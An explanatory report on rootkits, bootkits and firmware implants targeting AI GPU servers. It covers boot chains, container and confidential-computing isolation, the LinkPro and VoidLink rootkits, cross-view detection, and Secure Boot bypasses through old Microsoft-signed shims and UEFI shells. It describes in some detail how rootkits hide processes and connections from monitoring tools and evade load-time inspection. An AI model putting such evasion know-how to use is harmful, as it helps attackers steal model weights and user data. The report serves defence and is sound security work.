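# Attacks beneath the operating system on AI servers: rootkits, bootkits and firmware implants

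## What runs beneath the operating system on an AI server?

An AI server is a computer with several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training or running a large model. Its users mostly see the top layer of its software. Their program runs in a container, a packaged application that has its own restricted view of the machine and relies on the operating system. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, processes and devices for every program on the machine. Firmware sits under and beside the kernel. It is software that manufacturers store in a chip on the motherboard or in a device, and it runs independently of whatever operating system the owner installs.

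Malware can sit at each of these levels. A rootkit hides itself and keeps privileged control by altering what the system reports. A bootkit runs during start-up, before the operating system, so it can alter the kernel as it loads. A firmware implant is malicious code in the firmware, and it can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Security tools mostly run as programs on top of the kernel, so malware in or below the kernel is very hard for them to find.

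### The computers inside one server

One example is the DGX B300, a server that NVIDIA sells for training and running AI models. NVIDIA lists its components in an introduction to the system: eight B300 GPUs with a total of 2.3 terabytes of memory, two Intel Xeon processors, 2 terabytes of system memory and ten solid-state drives. Eight network cards connect the GPUs to the rest of a cluster. Two data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors, handle the storage and management networks.

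The operating system, a version of Ubuntu Linux, runs on the two Xeons, but much of the rest of the machine runs software too. The most powerful of the other computers inside the server is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for remote administration with its own network port. It works even when the server is off. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies are running, the DGX will not boot and only the BMC is available. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* explains that administrators use BMCs to switch machines on and off, open a remote console, change hardware settings and update firmware. They can do this whatever state the operating system is in.

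NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, lists firmware versions for 21 separate items, including the BMC, the motherboard firmware, the GPUs, the switches that connect the GPUs, the network cards, the drives and the power supplies. A few of the 21 are programmable logic chips rather than computers. Updating the motherboard side alone, one item after another, takes nearly two hours.

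Some of these items are large programs. The motherboard firmware, which prepares the hardware and starts the operating system, follows a standard named UEFI, the successor to the BIOS. In *Broken Trust*, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) used a tool that turns machine code back into approximate source code. They counted about 7.1 million lines for a laptop's UEFI firmware and 8.9 million for a BMC, compared with 6.5 million for the Linux kernel in its default configuration. They also found at least one high-severity vulnerability in 98% of the UEFI firmware released in 2025, although the average number per image is falling. Both work for Binarly, which sells firmware analysis. Their collection of 80,000 images covers the major computer vendors rather than AI servers in particular, but AI servers are unlikely to be a clear exception.

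### From power-on to a running model

Intel and AMD processors start up differently, and far more of AMD's process is public. The DGX uses Intel chips, but Supermicro sells a server with the same eight B300 GPUs and a choice of Intel or AMD processors, according to its *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*. The steps below follow the AMD version.

When the server powers on, a security processor starts before the main processor. It is a separate core inside the CPU package that runs vendor-signed firmware. Documentation from coreboot, an open-source replacement for motherboard firmware, describes the startup sequence on an early AMD chip for personal computers. The security processor first runs a small program that AMD fixes permanently into the chip. This program is the root of trust, the first component in the chain of checks, and nothing else checks it. It finds the next piece of AMD's code in the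 SPI flash, the motherboard memory chip that also holds the UEFI firmware, then verifies and runs that code. Further AMD code starts the main memory, unpacks the UEFI firmware into it and releases the main processor. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes the same order on EPYC, AMD's server line.

The same flash chip holds the security processor's firmware, which AMD signs, and the UEFI firmware, which comes largely from the motherboard manufacturer. AMD's design for protected virtual machines does not assume that anyone has verified the UEFI firmware. Some server makers add their own check. The DGX, for example, has external root-of-trust chips for its UEFI firmware and its BMC, and NVIDIA's attestation documentation describes how such chips report measurements of the firmware they protect.

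UEFI then works through three main phases. The first, SEC (for "security"), is a short piece of code that takes over from the hardware. The second is Pre-EFI Initialization (PEI). According to O'Reilly's *Pre-EFI Initialization (PEI)*, its two main jobs are to work out why the machine restarted and to provide a minimum of permanent memory for the next phase. On recent AMD chips, the memory is already running by the time PEI starts. UEFI does most of its work in the third phase, the Driver Execution Environment (DXE), where it loads drivers for the drives, the BMC and other devices.

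During start-up, UEFI also installs handlers for System Management Mode (SMM), a processor mode reserved for firmware. The kernel cannot read SMM's memory. The handlers stay in place after the operating system takes over, which is one reason firmware's role does not end at start-up.

At the end of DXE, UEFI chooses a boot device and hands control to a bootloader, a small program such as GRUB loaded from a disk or the network. If the operator has enabled Secure Boot, UEFI runs the bootloader only if it has an accepted signature. The bootloader loads the kernel, which takes over memory management and starts its drivers.

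One of those drivers starts another boot sequence inside each GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes this sequence for NVIDIA GPUs running in their protected mode. A controller on the GPU, the FSP, first checks and starts its own firmware. The kernel's driver then tells the FSP to start a second controller, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which receives the host's commands to the GPU. The GSP's firmware normally ships with the driver, so the operating system supplies part of the GPU's firmware every time the driver starts the GPU. The checks inside the GPU stop a hostile kernel from substituting its own version.

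If the operator divides the server among several customers, a hypervisor also runs at this point. It gives each customer a virtual machine with virtual processors, memory and devices, and each virtual machine goes through its own small boot sequence. The container starts last. The DGX comes with Docker, the common software for running containers, and an NVIDIA toolkit that gives them access to the GPUs. A program in the container reads the model from storage, copies it into GPU memory and starts to answer requests.

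### What enforces each boundary

Operators have four main ways to keep programs or customers apart on such a machine. They differ mostly in which component does the enforcing.

Containers are the lightest form of virtualisation. NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* defines them as operating system virtualisation combined with application packaging. A container is an ordinary process running on the host's kernel. Kernel features called namespaces limit what the process can see, and cgroups limit how much of the machine it can use. All containers on the server share the same kernel, and only that kernel isolates them from each other and from the rest of the host.

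A virtual machine has its own kernel. To break out of one, an attacker has to defeat the hypervisor, according to CyberDefenders' *Containerization*. The processor has hardware support for keeping each virtual machine inside its assigned memory, but the hypervisor decides which memory to assign.

Enclaves and confidential virtual machines are both trusted execution environments (TEEs), in which the processor protects memory and execution that the host's software is not supposed to read or alter. An enclave protects part of a single program, while a confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never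 hold, and it detects tampering. It also produces an attestation, a signed report of what the machine has loaded, which a customer can check remotely before sending any data.

The difference shows in the trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. For a container, it includes the kernel and nearly everything that ran before the kernel. For AMD's confidential virtual machines, Schlüter and colleagues list the hardware, the processor's microcode, the security processor's firmware and the virtual machine's own image. The design explicitly excludes UEFI and the hypervisor, but their paper shows that a malicious UEFI can still break the protection by misconfiguring the connections inside the processor.

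A model spends most of its time in GPU memory, so it needs protection there too. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, however, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection could therefore undermine the GPU's as well.

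A boundary holds only if the layer enforcing it is sound. When a program in a container asks for a list of running processes, the kernel supplies the answer. If an attacker has altered the kernel, the answer can be false, and nothing inside the container can correct it. The kernel depends in the same way on the code that loaded it. Ordinary isolation protects lower layers from the programs above them, but doesn't protect those programs from the layers below. Reshetova and Bilbao note in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers have historically planned for attackers in ordinary programs and a limited set of outside attackers who come in through the network or certain hardware ports, but not for a hostile host.

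The table shows how far an attacker can reach from each layer when no TEE is in use.

| Layer under the attacker's control | What the attacker can reach |
|---|---|
| Container | The container's own files and processes, and whatever else the kernel allows |
| Kernel or hypervisor | Every container and ordinary virtual machine on the server, and the data going to and from the GPUs |
| Bootloader | The kernel, as it loads |
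| UEFI firmware | The bootloader and kernel as they load, and the running kernel's memory through SMM |
| Security processor | Everything that starts after it |
| BMC | Power, remote console, hardware settings and firmware updates |
| GPU, network card or drive | Data passing through the device, and main memory if the processor does not restrict the device's access |

The BMC and the devices sit beside the other layers rather than above or below them, and what they can do to the kernel depends on how the manufacturer wired the board and how the operator configured it. A compromised network card may give an attacker no further access on one server, but the same card may give access to everything on a badly configured one.

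### Rootkits, bootkits and firmware implants

What it takes to get rid of malware depends mainly on where its code is stored.

| Malware | Where it lives | When it runs | Survives a reboot? | Survives reinstallation? | Survives a new disk? | Survives a new motherboard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel rootkit | Kernel memory, often with a copy on disk | Once the kernel has loaded it | Only if something on disk reloads it | No, if the installer wipes the disk | No | Yes, if the old disk moves across |
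| Bootkit | Usually the disk's boot partition | After UEFI has prepared the hardware, before the kernel | Yes | Only if the installer leaves the boot files alone | No | Yes, if the old disk moves across and the new board accepts the bootkit |
| Implant in UEFI firmware | SPI flash | Early in start-up, and afterwards if it uses SMM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the flash chip leaves with the old board |
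| Implant in the BMC | The BMC's own flash | Whenever the server has power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the BMC moves across |
| Implant in a GPU, network card or drive | Flash in the device | Whenever the device has power | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is in that disk | Yes, if the device moves across |

The last column matters when a technician replaces parts. On the DGX B300, the BMC sits on its own replaceable module, so a technician could swap the motherboard, plug the old module back in and carry an implant across to the new board.

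Real malware often combines these types. Matrosov and Pagani describe an example Windows bootkit that exploits a firmware flaw, intercepts each stage of the boot process and then installs a rootkit in the kernel. The bootkit lets the attacker's code run before the operating system has finished loading, and the rootkit hides the attack once the system is running.

### How attackers get there

Most attacks below the kernel start with administrator rights on the machine. An administrator can load new code into the kernel, rewrite the boot partition and start a firmware update. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* has administrators activate new BMC, UEFI and GPU firmware with commands from the running operating system, and also allows updates over the network through the BMC. Administrator rights are not always enough, because a component that checks signatures should reject firmware the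 vendor did not sign. The attacker then needs a flaw in the check or an old signed version with a known vulnerability.

An attacker may be able to get those rights by ordinary means. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the young, fast-changing software that surrounds deployed models, much of which operators run outside hardened environments. An inference server (the program that answers requests to a model) without a password can let a stranger copy or poison models. Some workflow tools let users run code, so if one is open to the network, outsiders can run code on the host. An attacker who gets in this way usually starts near the top of the stack, with the rights of one program, and has to work downwards. A flaw in the BMC's network interface would let them bypass most of the layers in between.

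Attackers can compromise a server through its supply chain before it is switched on. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, which covers the company's previous model, lists firmware for parts from Intel, Broadcom, Astera Labs, Samsung, Micron, Kioxia, Delta and others. An attacker could tamper with the code at any of these companies or with the parts on their way to the data centre. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also includes hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits inside a chip, though it cites research papers on them and no incidents.

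Someone with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack it, such as rewriting a flash chip or intercepting signals on the wiring. The same survey describes the Hermes attack, in which researchers extracted entire neural networks from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode now encrypts that link, but the operator has to turn it on. Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. A technician or administrator with a legitimate pass already has much of this access.

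### Why an AI server is worth the effort

Firmware attacks are slow and expensive to develop, so they make sense only against a valuable target. The obvious one is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A single server can hold a full set. Asad and Grunseid, for example, ran a 397-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up roughly 400 gigabytes, which would fit on any one of the DGX's eight larger drives.

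Without confidential computing, the weights sit unencrypted in the server's memory while the model runs, along with users' prompts, the model's answers and the intermediate results stored for each conversation. During a training run, training data also passes through the server. Most servers also hold credentials, such as passwords and keys for storage systems and other services. For some attackers, these may be more useful than the other data because they give access to the rest of the cluster.

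AI developers have more than theft to guard against. In a draft standard for withstanding the most capable states, Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a model's inputs, which an attacker could use to plant a backdoor, and its outputs, which a rival could use to imitate the model. They plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An attacker with those resources could afford to develop firmware attacks. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority, and hardware-based protection for weights, code and data in use as the fourth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells AI security services.

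Some AI cluster providers rent out bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines with no provider hypervisor underneath. Each customer gets administrator rights on the hardware without having to break in, and the next customer gets the same motherboard, BMC and GPUs. Unless the provider checks or rewrites the firmware between customers, an implant could pass from one to the next.

Many clusters start their servers over the network. NVIDIA's *Initial Cluster Setup* tells operators to make network boot the default on DGX machines and to disable the other boot options. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration for Node Provisioning*, the cluster's management software then detects each server's processor type and picks the matching installer, with one default system image for each type. If a server takes a clean image every time it starts, malware on its disk is unlikely to survive, which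 gives an attacker more reason to target the firmware. The attacker could also target the machine that distributes the images, in which case replacing disks on the other servers would not help.

Scale also helps both attackers and defenders. A large GPU cloud may have thousands of servers of the same model on shared management networks, all with much the same firmware, so an attack that works on one will probably work on most of them. But when thousands of machines should be running identical firmware, one that differs is much easier to spot.

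## How does a kernel rootkit defeat container isolation?

All the containers on a server share one kernel, so an attacker who gets code into that kernel has its access to every container. The attacker doesn't have to break into them one by one.

### How one kernel divides its containers

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must make a system call, a request to the kernel. The kernel keeps a record of every process, including the namespaces it belongs to. When a process in a container requests a list of processes, the kernel returns only those in its namespace. The same process may be number 1 in its container and number 48,211 on the host. Other namespaces limit which disks and network connections a process can see. To apply cgroup limits, the kernel tracks the memory and processor time each group uses.

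Operators can also use seccomp, Linux's system call filter, to make the kernel reject any call that a container's profile doesn't allow. Filtering helps because a bug in any kernel code the container can reach might let an attacker out. Linux also splits the administrator's powers into about 40 "capabilities", and container software normally withholds most of them. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025), which proposes a monitoring tool for containers, points out that seccomp does not address the misuse of capabilities a container still has.

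All of these are checks that the kernel makes when a program asks for something. Code inside the kernel doesn't have to ask.

### What code in the kernel can do

The kernel gives each process its own map of memory, and the processor stops the process from reaching anything outside that map. The kernel also normally keeps a map of all the machine's memory for its own use, so a rootkit in the kernel can read and change the memory of any process in any container. On an AI server, that includes prompts and any model weights in main memory, unless they are inside a confidential virtual machine.

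Kernel code can also falsify the data that monitoring tools receive. The standard Linux command for listing processes, `ps`, reads a special directory named /proc, where the kernel provides one entry for each process. A rootkit can intercept, or "hook", the kernel function that lists directories and remove an entry from its output before `ps` receives it. The hidden process keeps running because the kernel doesn't use /proc to allocate processor time. A security agent on the same machine gets the same edited list.

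### Getting into the kernel

A rootkit hides an intrusion that has already happened. To install one, an attacker needs administrator rights on the host. Administrator rights inside an ordinary container aren't enough, because the container lacks the capabilities needed to load kernel code, so an attacker who starts there has to escape first. On a bare-metal server, the customer has administrator rights on the host from the start.

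An attacker can sometimes escape a container easily, without exploiting a kernel bug. Synacktiv's *LinkPro* describes a rootkit that the French security company found in 2025 while investigating a break-in on Amazon's cloud. The attackers entered through a vulnerable, internet-facing Jenkins server, which builds and deploys software. From there they started a malicious container on several clusters run by Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. They gave the container read and write access to the host's whole disk, so they had administrator access to the host's files, which they used to collect other containers' credentials. A few weeks later they installed the LinkPro rootkit on several of the machines. Synacktiv thinks the attackers were after money but could not identify them.

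Attackers can also get administrator (root) rights through kernel bugs. Elastic Security Labs' *Copy Fail and DirtyFrag* (May 2026) describes two Linux vulnerabilities that reliably give an attacker root. Whether such a bug works from inside a container depends on which system calls and capabilities the container is allowed.

### Kernel modules and eBPF programs

Most Linux kernel rootkits are either loadable kernel modules or eBPF programs. A module is kernel code that an administrator can add while the system is running, and most drivers are modules. Once loaded, a module can do anything the kernel can. A malicious one can hide files, processes and network connections, and remove itself from the kernel's list of modules.

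That freedom makes module rootkits fragile. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Hooked on Linux*, attackers have to tailor them closely to the kernel version, a mistake can crash the machine, and a kernel update can break them. Kernel developers also keep closing off old techniques. For years, rootkits overwrote entries in the table that the kernel used to find the code for each system call, but Linux 6.9 stopped using the table for this. Elastic's researchers then published FlipSwitch, a technique that alters the replacement code instead, so intercepting system calls is now harder but still possible.

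eBPF is a Linux feature for loading small programs into the kernel, where they run whenever a chosen event occurs. Operators use it for monitoring and networking. The kernel checks each program before it runs and rejects those with endless loops or illegal memory access, so an eBPF rootkit is less likely to crash the server. It also doesn't appear in the list of modules, and module signature checks don't apply to it.

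An eBPF program can't freely rewrite the kernel. It has to work through a fixed set of about 192 helper functions (Susini and Muir, 2026, *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits*). Some of these are enough for a rootkit. One can change the memory of an ordinary program, and another can replace the result that certain kernel functions return. LinkPro used eBPF to hide its files, up to ten processes and its own eBPF programs.

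LinkPro also shows how much these rootkits depend on the kernel's configuration. To hide its eBPF programs, it needs an optional kernel feature, which Synacktiv found switched on in recent kernels for Amazon Linux and Ubuntu 24.04. Without that feature, the kernel rejects the hiding code, and LinkPro falls back on a shared library that hides things only from programs that load it. The hiding is imperfect even with the feature. When Susini and Muir tested it on a live kernel, the list of eBPF programs stopped at the hidden one, so every later program disappeared too, but asking the kernel for a program by its number still worked.

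### VoidLink

In December 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found a small group of unfamiliar Linux malware samples. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) identifies them as a framework that its developer named VoidLink, with an implant for infected machines and a web dashboard for controlling them. VoidLink can detect whether it is running on Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or Tencent's cloud, and whether it is inside a Docker container or a Kubernetes cluster. It also checks for security products and operates more cautiously if it finds them.

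The dashboard offered 37 plugins. Some search for ways out of a container or for excessive permissions in Kubernetes. Others steal SSH keys, passwords and tokens, spread to other machines over SSH, or wipe logs. Not all are useful. One is an empty test, and another exploits a known Linux bug but is compiled for Mac. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) lists the weaknesses that the container-escape plugin probably checks for, including full container privileges, attached host directories and access to the program that controls Docker.

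Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, found that the VoidLink implant sends the victim's kernel version to the attacker's server, which compiles a matching rootkit and sends it back. Earlier kernel-module rootkits either carried a few ready-made versions or needed a compiler on the victim's machine. Compiling on the attacker's server removes much of the fragility that had limited these rootkits, and Sysdig had not seen this method in any other documented malware.

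Source code, compiled modules and deployment scripts for the kernel part later leaked. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* traces at least four generations of it, for systems from CentOS 7 to Ubuntu 22.04. The kernel part combines both types of rootkit. A module hides processes, files and some network connections, and an eBPF program hides connections from `ss`, a common network tool that gets its data by a different route. The kernel sends `ss` a chain of records, each starting with its length. To hide a record, VoidLink increases the length given in the previous one, so `ss` skips the hidden record.

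The module poses as AMD's memory-encryption driver, which an administrator might well expect on a cloud server. Operators can control it with specially formed ping packets, so it needs no open network port. The newest version waits three seconds after loading before it installs any hooks, so it evades tools that inspect a module only as it loads.

#### Did one developer build it with AI?

Check Point first thought a well-funded team had made VoidLink, but changed its mind after the developer left planning files in an open directory on a server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) argues from these files that one person probably directed the project and that AI wrote nearly all of the code. The developer had TRAE SOLO, a commercial coding agent from ByteDance, write specifications and schedules for three imaginary teams before it wrote the malware. The earliest plan is dated 27 November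 2025. By 4 December, a working system had more than 88,000 lines of code, according to a test report. Check Point's researchers gave TRAE the same specifications and got code that resembled VoidLink's.

The leaked kernel code supports the view that AI helped write the malware. Elastic Security Labs found tutorial-style comments on trivial lines, numbered rounds of fixes that read like successive requests to a chatbot, and ten versions of the program that hides connections from `ss`. Sysdig had put the chance of AI assistance at 70–80% from the malware alone.

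The evidence that VoidLink's developer relied heavily on AI is strong, but "under a week" probably overstates the speed. Check Point itself found signs that the developer gave the AI a small existing codebase to start from. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, knows of VoidLink victims from September 2025, two months before the earliest leaked plan. Talos suggests that these victims had version 1.0 and that the leaked plans are for version 2.0. If so, the reported week covers a rewrite, which is still very fast for 88,000 lines.

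It is less clear how much skill VoidLink took to build. Elastic concludes that people with moderate Linux knowledge can now produce kernel rootkits with AI's help. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) credits the developer with deep security knowledge and a disciplined method, and finds that most criminals on forums still just ask a chatbot for malware. Check Point's view seems to fit the evidence on VoidLink better, since someone had to test modules on particular kernels and recognise which approaches made them unstable. But coding agents have improved a great deal since late 2025, so less skill is probably needed now.

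#### Has anyone used it in real attacks?

Check Point had seen no real VoidLink infections when it published its first report in January 2026. Elastic later took two internet addresses in the leaked control script as a sign of real targets. This is weak evidence, because Elastic also lists both addresses as the operator's, and Sysdig found that VoidLink downloads its code from one of them.

Better evidence comes from Cisco Talos, in *New threat actor, UAT-9921, leverages VoidLink framework in campaigns* (Boyd, Malhotra and colleagues, 10 February 2026). Talos knows of multiple victims between September 2025 and January 2026, mostly technology companies and some in financial services. The attackers got in with credentials they already had or through flaws in Java software, particularly Apache Dubbo, then installed VoidLink and scanned for other machines. Talos can't rule out that these were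 authorised security exercises, partly because VoidLink keeps an audit trail and has a separate view-only role. Talos doesn't name the victims or say how many had the kernel rootkit running rather than just the rest of the framework.

### Finding a hidden process

Cross-view detection compares two descriptions of the same machine obtained in different ways. If a rootkit has altered only one, the descriptions will differ.

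Suppose an operator suspects a GPU server that runs as a virtual machine. At noon they save the list of processes that its kernel reports. A minute later, the hypervisor pauses the machine and copies its memory to a file, known as a memory image. Software on another computer searches the image for the kernel's internal process records, without running any of the suspect kernel's code. An invented result might look like this:

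| Process | In the kernel's list? | In the memory image? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2210, inference server | Yes | Yes | Normal |
| 5120, backup script | Yes | No | It ended after noon |
| 5133, log cleaner | No | Yes, started at 12:00:40 | It began after noon |
| 4417, a program with no file on disk | No | Yes, started three days ago | Something is hiding it |

The one-minute gap explains the backup script and the log cleaner, but process 4417 was running the whole time, so the kernel should have listed it. A rootkit can't simply erase the internal record as well, because the kernel needs it to run the process. From the memory image, an analyst can also identify the process's container and look for the hook that hid it.

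Quicker checks work on a live system. *DIY Linux Kernel Rootkit Detection* describes a rootkit that removes a process from the directory listing but still lets other programs find it by its process ID, so a script can find it by trying every possible ID. For most of Linux's history, there were at most 32,768. VoidLink's newest version is harder to catch this way because the kernel returns a "no such process" error when a program sends a signal to a hidden process.

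The two views being compared also have to be independent. Elastic Security Labs suggests comparing the output of `ps` with a direct listing of /proc, but both rely on the function that VoidLink hooks, so they would probably leave out the same processes. Elastic does recommend repeating such checks from a trusted kernel.

Taking a memory image of an AI server poses practical problems. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor to copy its memory, and a rootkit can interfere with a tool that runs on the suspect kernel. If the server is a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor can copy only encrypted memory. The DGX B300's 2 terabytes of system memory would take a long time to copy, and the copy may contain prompts and model weights that the operator must protect.

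### How well the defences work

Module signing is the most direct defence against malicious modules. If the operator enforces it, the kernel loads only modules signed with a key it accepts, which should stop VoidLink's module unless the attacker has such a key. Enforcement is slightly harder on GPU servers because NVIDIA's driver is a module from outside the standard kernel, and operators who build it themselves need a signing key. If they leave that key on the server, an attacker with administrator rights can sign a rootkit with it. A bootkit can also switch off the signature check before the kernel starts.

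Kernel lockdown, available since Linux 5.4, stops even an administrator from changing the running kernel in other ways, such as writing directly to its memory. An attacker who can exploit a kernel bug may still get around both lockdown and module signing.

eBPF is harder to restrict because many monitoring and networking tools need it. Elastic suggests a setting that turns it off for unprivileged users. That is sensible, but VoidLink and LinkPro load their programs with administrator rights, so it wouldn't stop either of them. Limiting eBPF to a few named programs, which Elastic also recommends, should help more.

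Operators can also record what each eBPF program can do before it runs. Susini and Muir, who work for the monitoring company Datadog, argue that loading is the last point at which the kernel's information about a program can be trusted. Their tool records which helper functions the program contains. The helpers that VoidLink and LinkPro depend on have almost no legitimate use in production monitoring, so their presence is a good warning sign. However, the tool must be running before the rootkit is loaded, and the operator should send its records to another machine immediately.

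Runtime integrity checks look for unexpected changes to the kernel's code or for hooks on sensitive functions. Regular checks could catch VoidLink after its three-second wait, but VoidLink also filters some of the files in which the kernel lists hooks and modules. Scanning files for known malware is weaker still, and Elastic Security Labs found it often unreliable against Linux rootkits, even when the rootkits had only trivial changes.

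Sandboxes stop containers from sharing the host's kernel directly. Kata Containers runs each container, or a small group of them, in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the containers in that virtual machine and must still defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host, and handles most system calls itself. Both make kernel bugs much less useful for escaping. They would have done little against the LinkPro attackers, who could deploy their own containers and attach the host's disk to them. A sandbox also doesn't protect its contents from a rootkit that is already in the host's kernel.

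Sandboxes also slow programs somewhat, take up extra memory, and are harder to use with GPUs. With Kata, the operator usually gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. gVisor can pass requests through to the host's GPU driver, but an attacker could still exploit a bug in that driver to get into the host's kernel.

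## How do bootkits get past Secure Boot?

Module signing keeps out most kernel rootkits unless a bootkit has switched it off first. The main defence against bootkits is Secure Boot, UEFI's own signature check. To get past it, attackers usually look for a program that the firmware still trusts and that will load their code. They rarely try to break the cryptography.

### The keys and lists

Secure Boot keeps its settings in four variables in the motherboard's flash memory. The table follows NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025).

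| Variable | Contents | Who usually controls it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate | The machine's manufacturer | Approves changes to the KEK |
| Key exchange key (KEK) | One or more certificates | Microsoft and the manufacturer | Approves changes to db and dbx |
| db | Certificates, and hashes of single programs | Microsoft and the manufacturer | Lists what may run |
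| dbx | Certificates, and hashes of single programs | Mostly Microsoft | Lists what must not run |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The firmware runs a program only if it matches db and does not match dbx. The firmware doesn't check programs against the PK or KEK, but anyone who holds one of their private keys can rewrite db and dbx.

Most computers ship with Microsoft's certificates in db. One covers Windows. Another, the Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011, covers other companies' boot software, including Linux bootloaders, recovery tools and option ROMs (the start-up code on add-in cards). A company submits its program to Microsoft, and if Microsoft signs it, nearly every UEFI machine will run it.

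Linux distributions update their bootloaders and kernels too often to ask Microsoft for a signature each time. They use a shim, a small bootloader that Microsoft signs once and that contains the distribution's own certificate. The distribution can then sign new versions of the main bootloader, GRUB, and the kernel with its own key. At boot, the firmware checks the shim, the shim checks GRUB, and GRUB checks the kernel.

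The shim also accepts Machine Owner Keys (MOKs), which the machine's owner adds. GPU operators who build NVIDIA's driver themselves often add their signing key this way. Software can change the list of MOKs only during start-up, so adding one normally requires someone at the keyboard or, on a server, someone using the BMC's remote console.

### Old programs with valid signatures

A signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but the program can still have bugs. When a vendor fixes one, the old version's signature stays valid. An attacker can copy that old version to a machine that never had it, and the firmware will run it. Researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver", after a similar trick with Windows drivers. The attack requires administrator rights and a restart.

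To stop this, someone has to add the old program to dbx. Secure Boot's protection therefore depends on revocations, and many modules might need revoking. *Signed and Dangerous* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) compared a database of more than 10 million UEFI modules with recent firmware from most large manufacturers. The average firmware image trusted about 1,500 of the modules, and some trusted more than 4,000. An exploitable bug in any one of them could be enough to get past Secure Boot. Such bugs are also easier to exploit because none of the firmware for Intel and AMD processors used stack canaries, a basic protection against memory corruption.

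#### Eleven forgotten shims

In July 2026, the security company ESET described 11 shims, all version 0.9 or older, that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. They worked on any UEFI machine that trusted Microsoft's third-party 2011 certificate, whatever its operating system. The main exception was a class of Windows 11 PCs that should have that certificate switched off by default.

CERT/CC, a US group that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists the affected products in *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026). They include Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2, Oracle Linux 7.2, a disk-wiping tool, PC diagnostics software and a system from Finland's school exam board. Dell, HPE and Supermicro, which sell AI servers, gave CERT/CC no statement. The lack of a statement matters less than it would for most flaws, because a machine's exposure depends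 on its certificates and its dbx, not on who made it.

The shims are dangerous mostly because of the other programs they allow to run. Each accepts anywhere from a few to nearly a hundred, many of them old copies of GRUB with well-known bugs. ESET demonstrated an attack using Oracle's shim and a copy of GRUB that can load unsigned code because of a flaw published in 2015. The attack required no memory corruption and little skill.

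Old shims also lack newer protections. Those before version 0.9 ignore the owner's list of revoked MOKs. All 11 shims have a flaw that can hide a revoked certificate from the shim's check. The shim's developers fixed this flaw about ten years ago.

At least one of the shims dates from 2013. Schneier (2026), in *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot*, quotes an article saying Secure Boot was trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. The technique is simple, but an attacker needed administrator rights and had to know that such a shim existed. ESET's report mentions no attacks that used the shims.

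Microsoft revoked all 11 shims on 9 June 2026. There may be more like them, because nobody has a full list of the shims signed before 2017. Since then, volunteers have reviewed new shims in public before Microsoft signs them.

#### Vendor tools and UEFI shells

The same problem affects other signed programs. CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025) describes CVE-2025-3052, a flaw in firmware tools from DT Research, a maker of rugged computers. The tools read a memory address from a stored setting without checking it, so an attacker who can change that setting can make the tools overwrite the firmware's signature check. DT Research meant the tools only for its own devices, where the setting is locked. But Microsoft had signed them, so they also ran on other manufacturers' machines, including some where the setting wasn't locked. Microsoft revoked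 14 versions in June 2025.

A UEFI shell is a command line for technicians that runs before the operating system. Many shells have commands that edit memory directly, so anyone who can start one of these can switch off Secure Boot's checks without finding a bug. Matrosov and Pagani found 30 shells that hundreds of device models trusted. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists 11 shells and a copy of GRUB, signed with keys belonging to Acer, AMD, ASUS, Gigabyte and others. These are less of a threat than the 11 shims because each works only on machines that trust its vendor's certificate. Supermicro told CERT/CC that the issue did not apply to its products.

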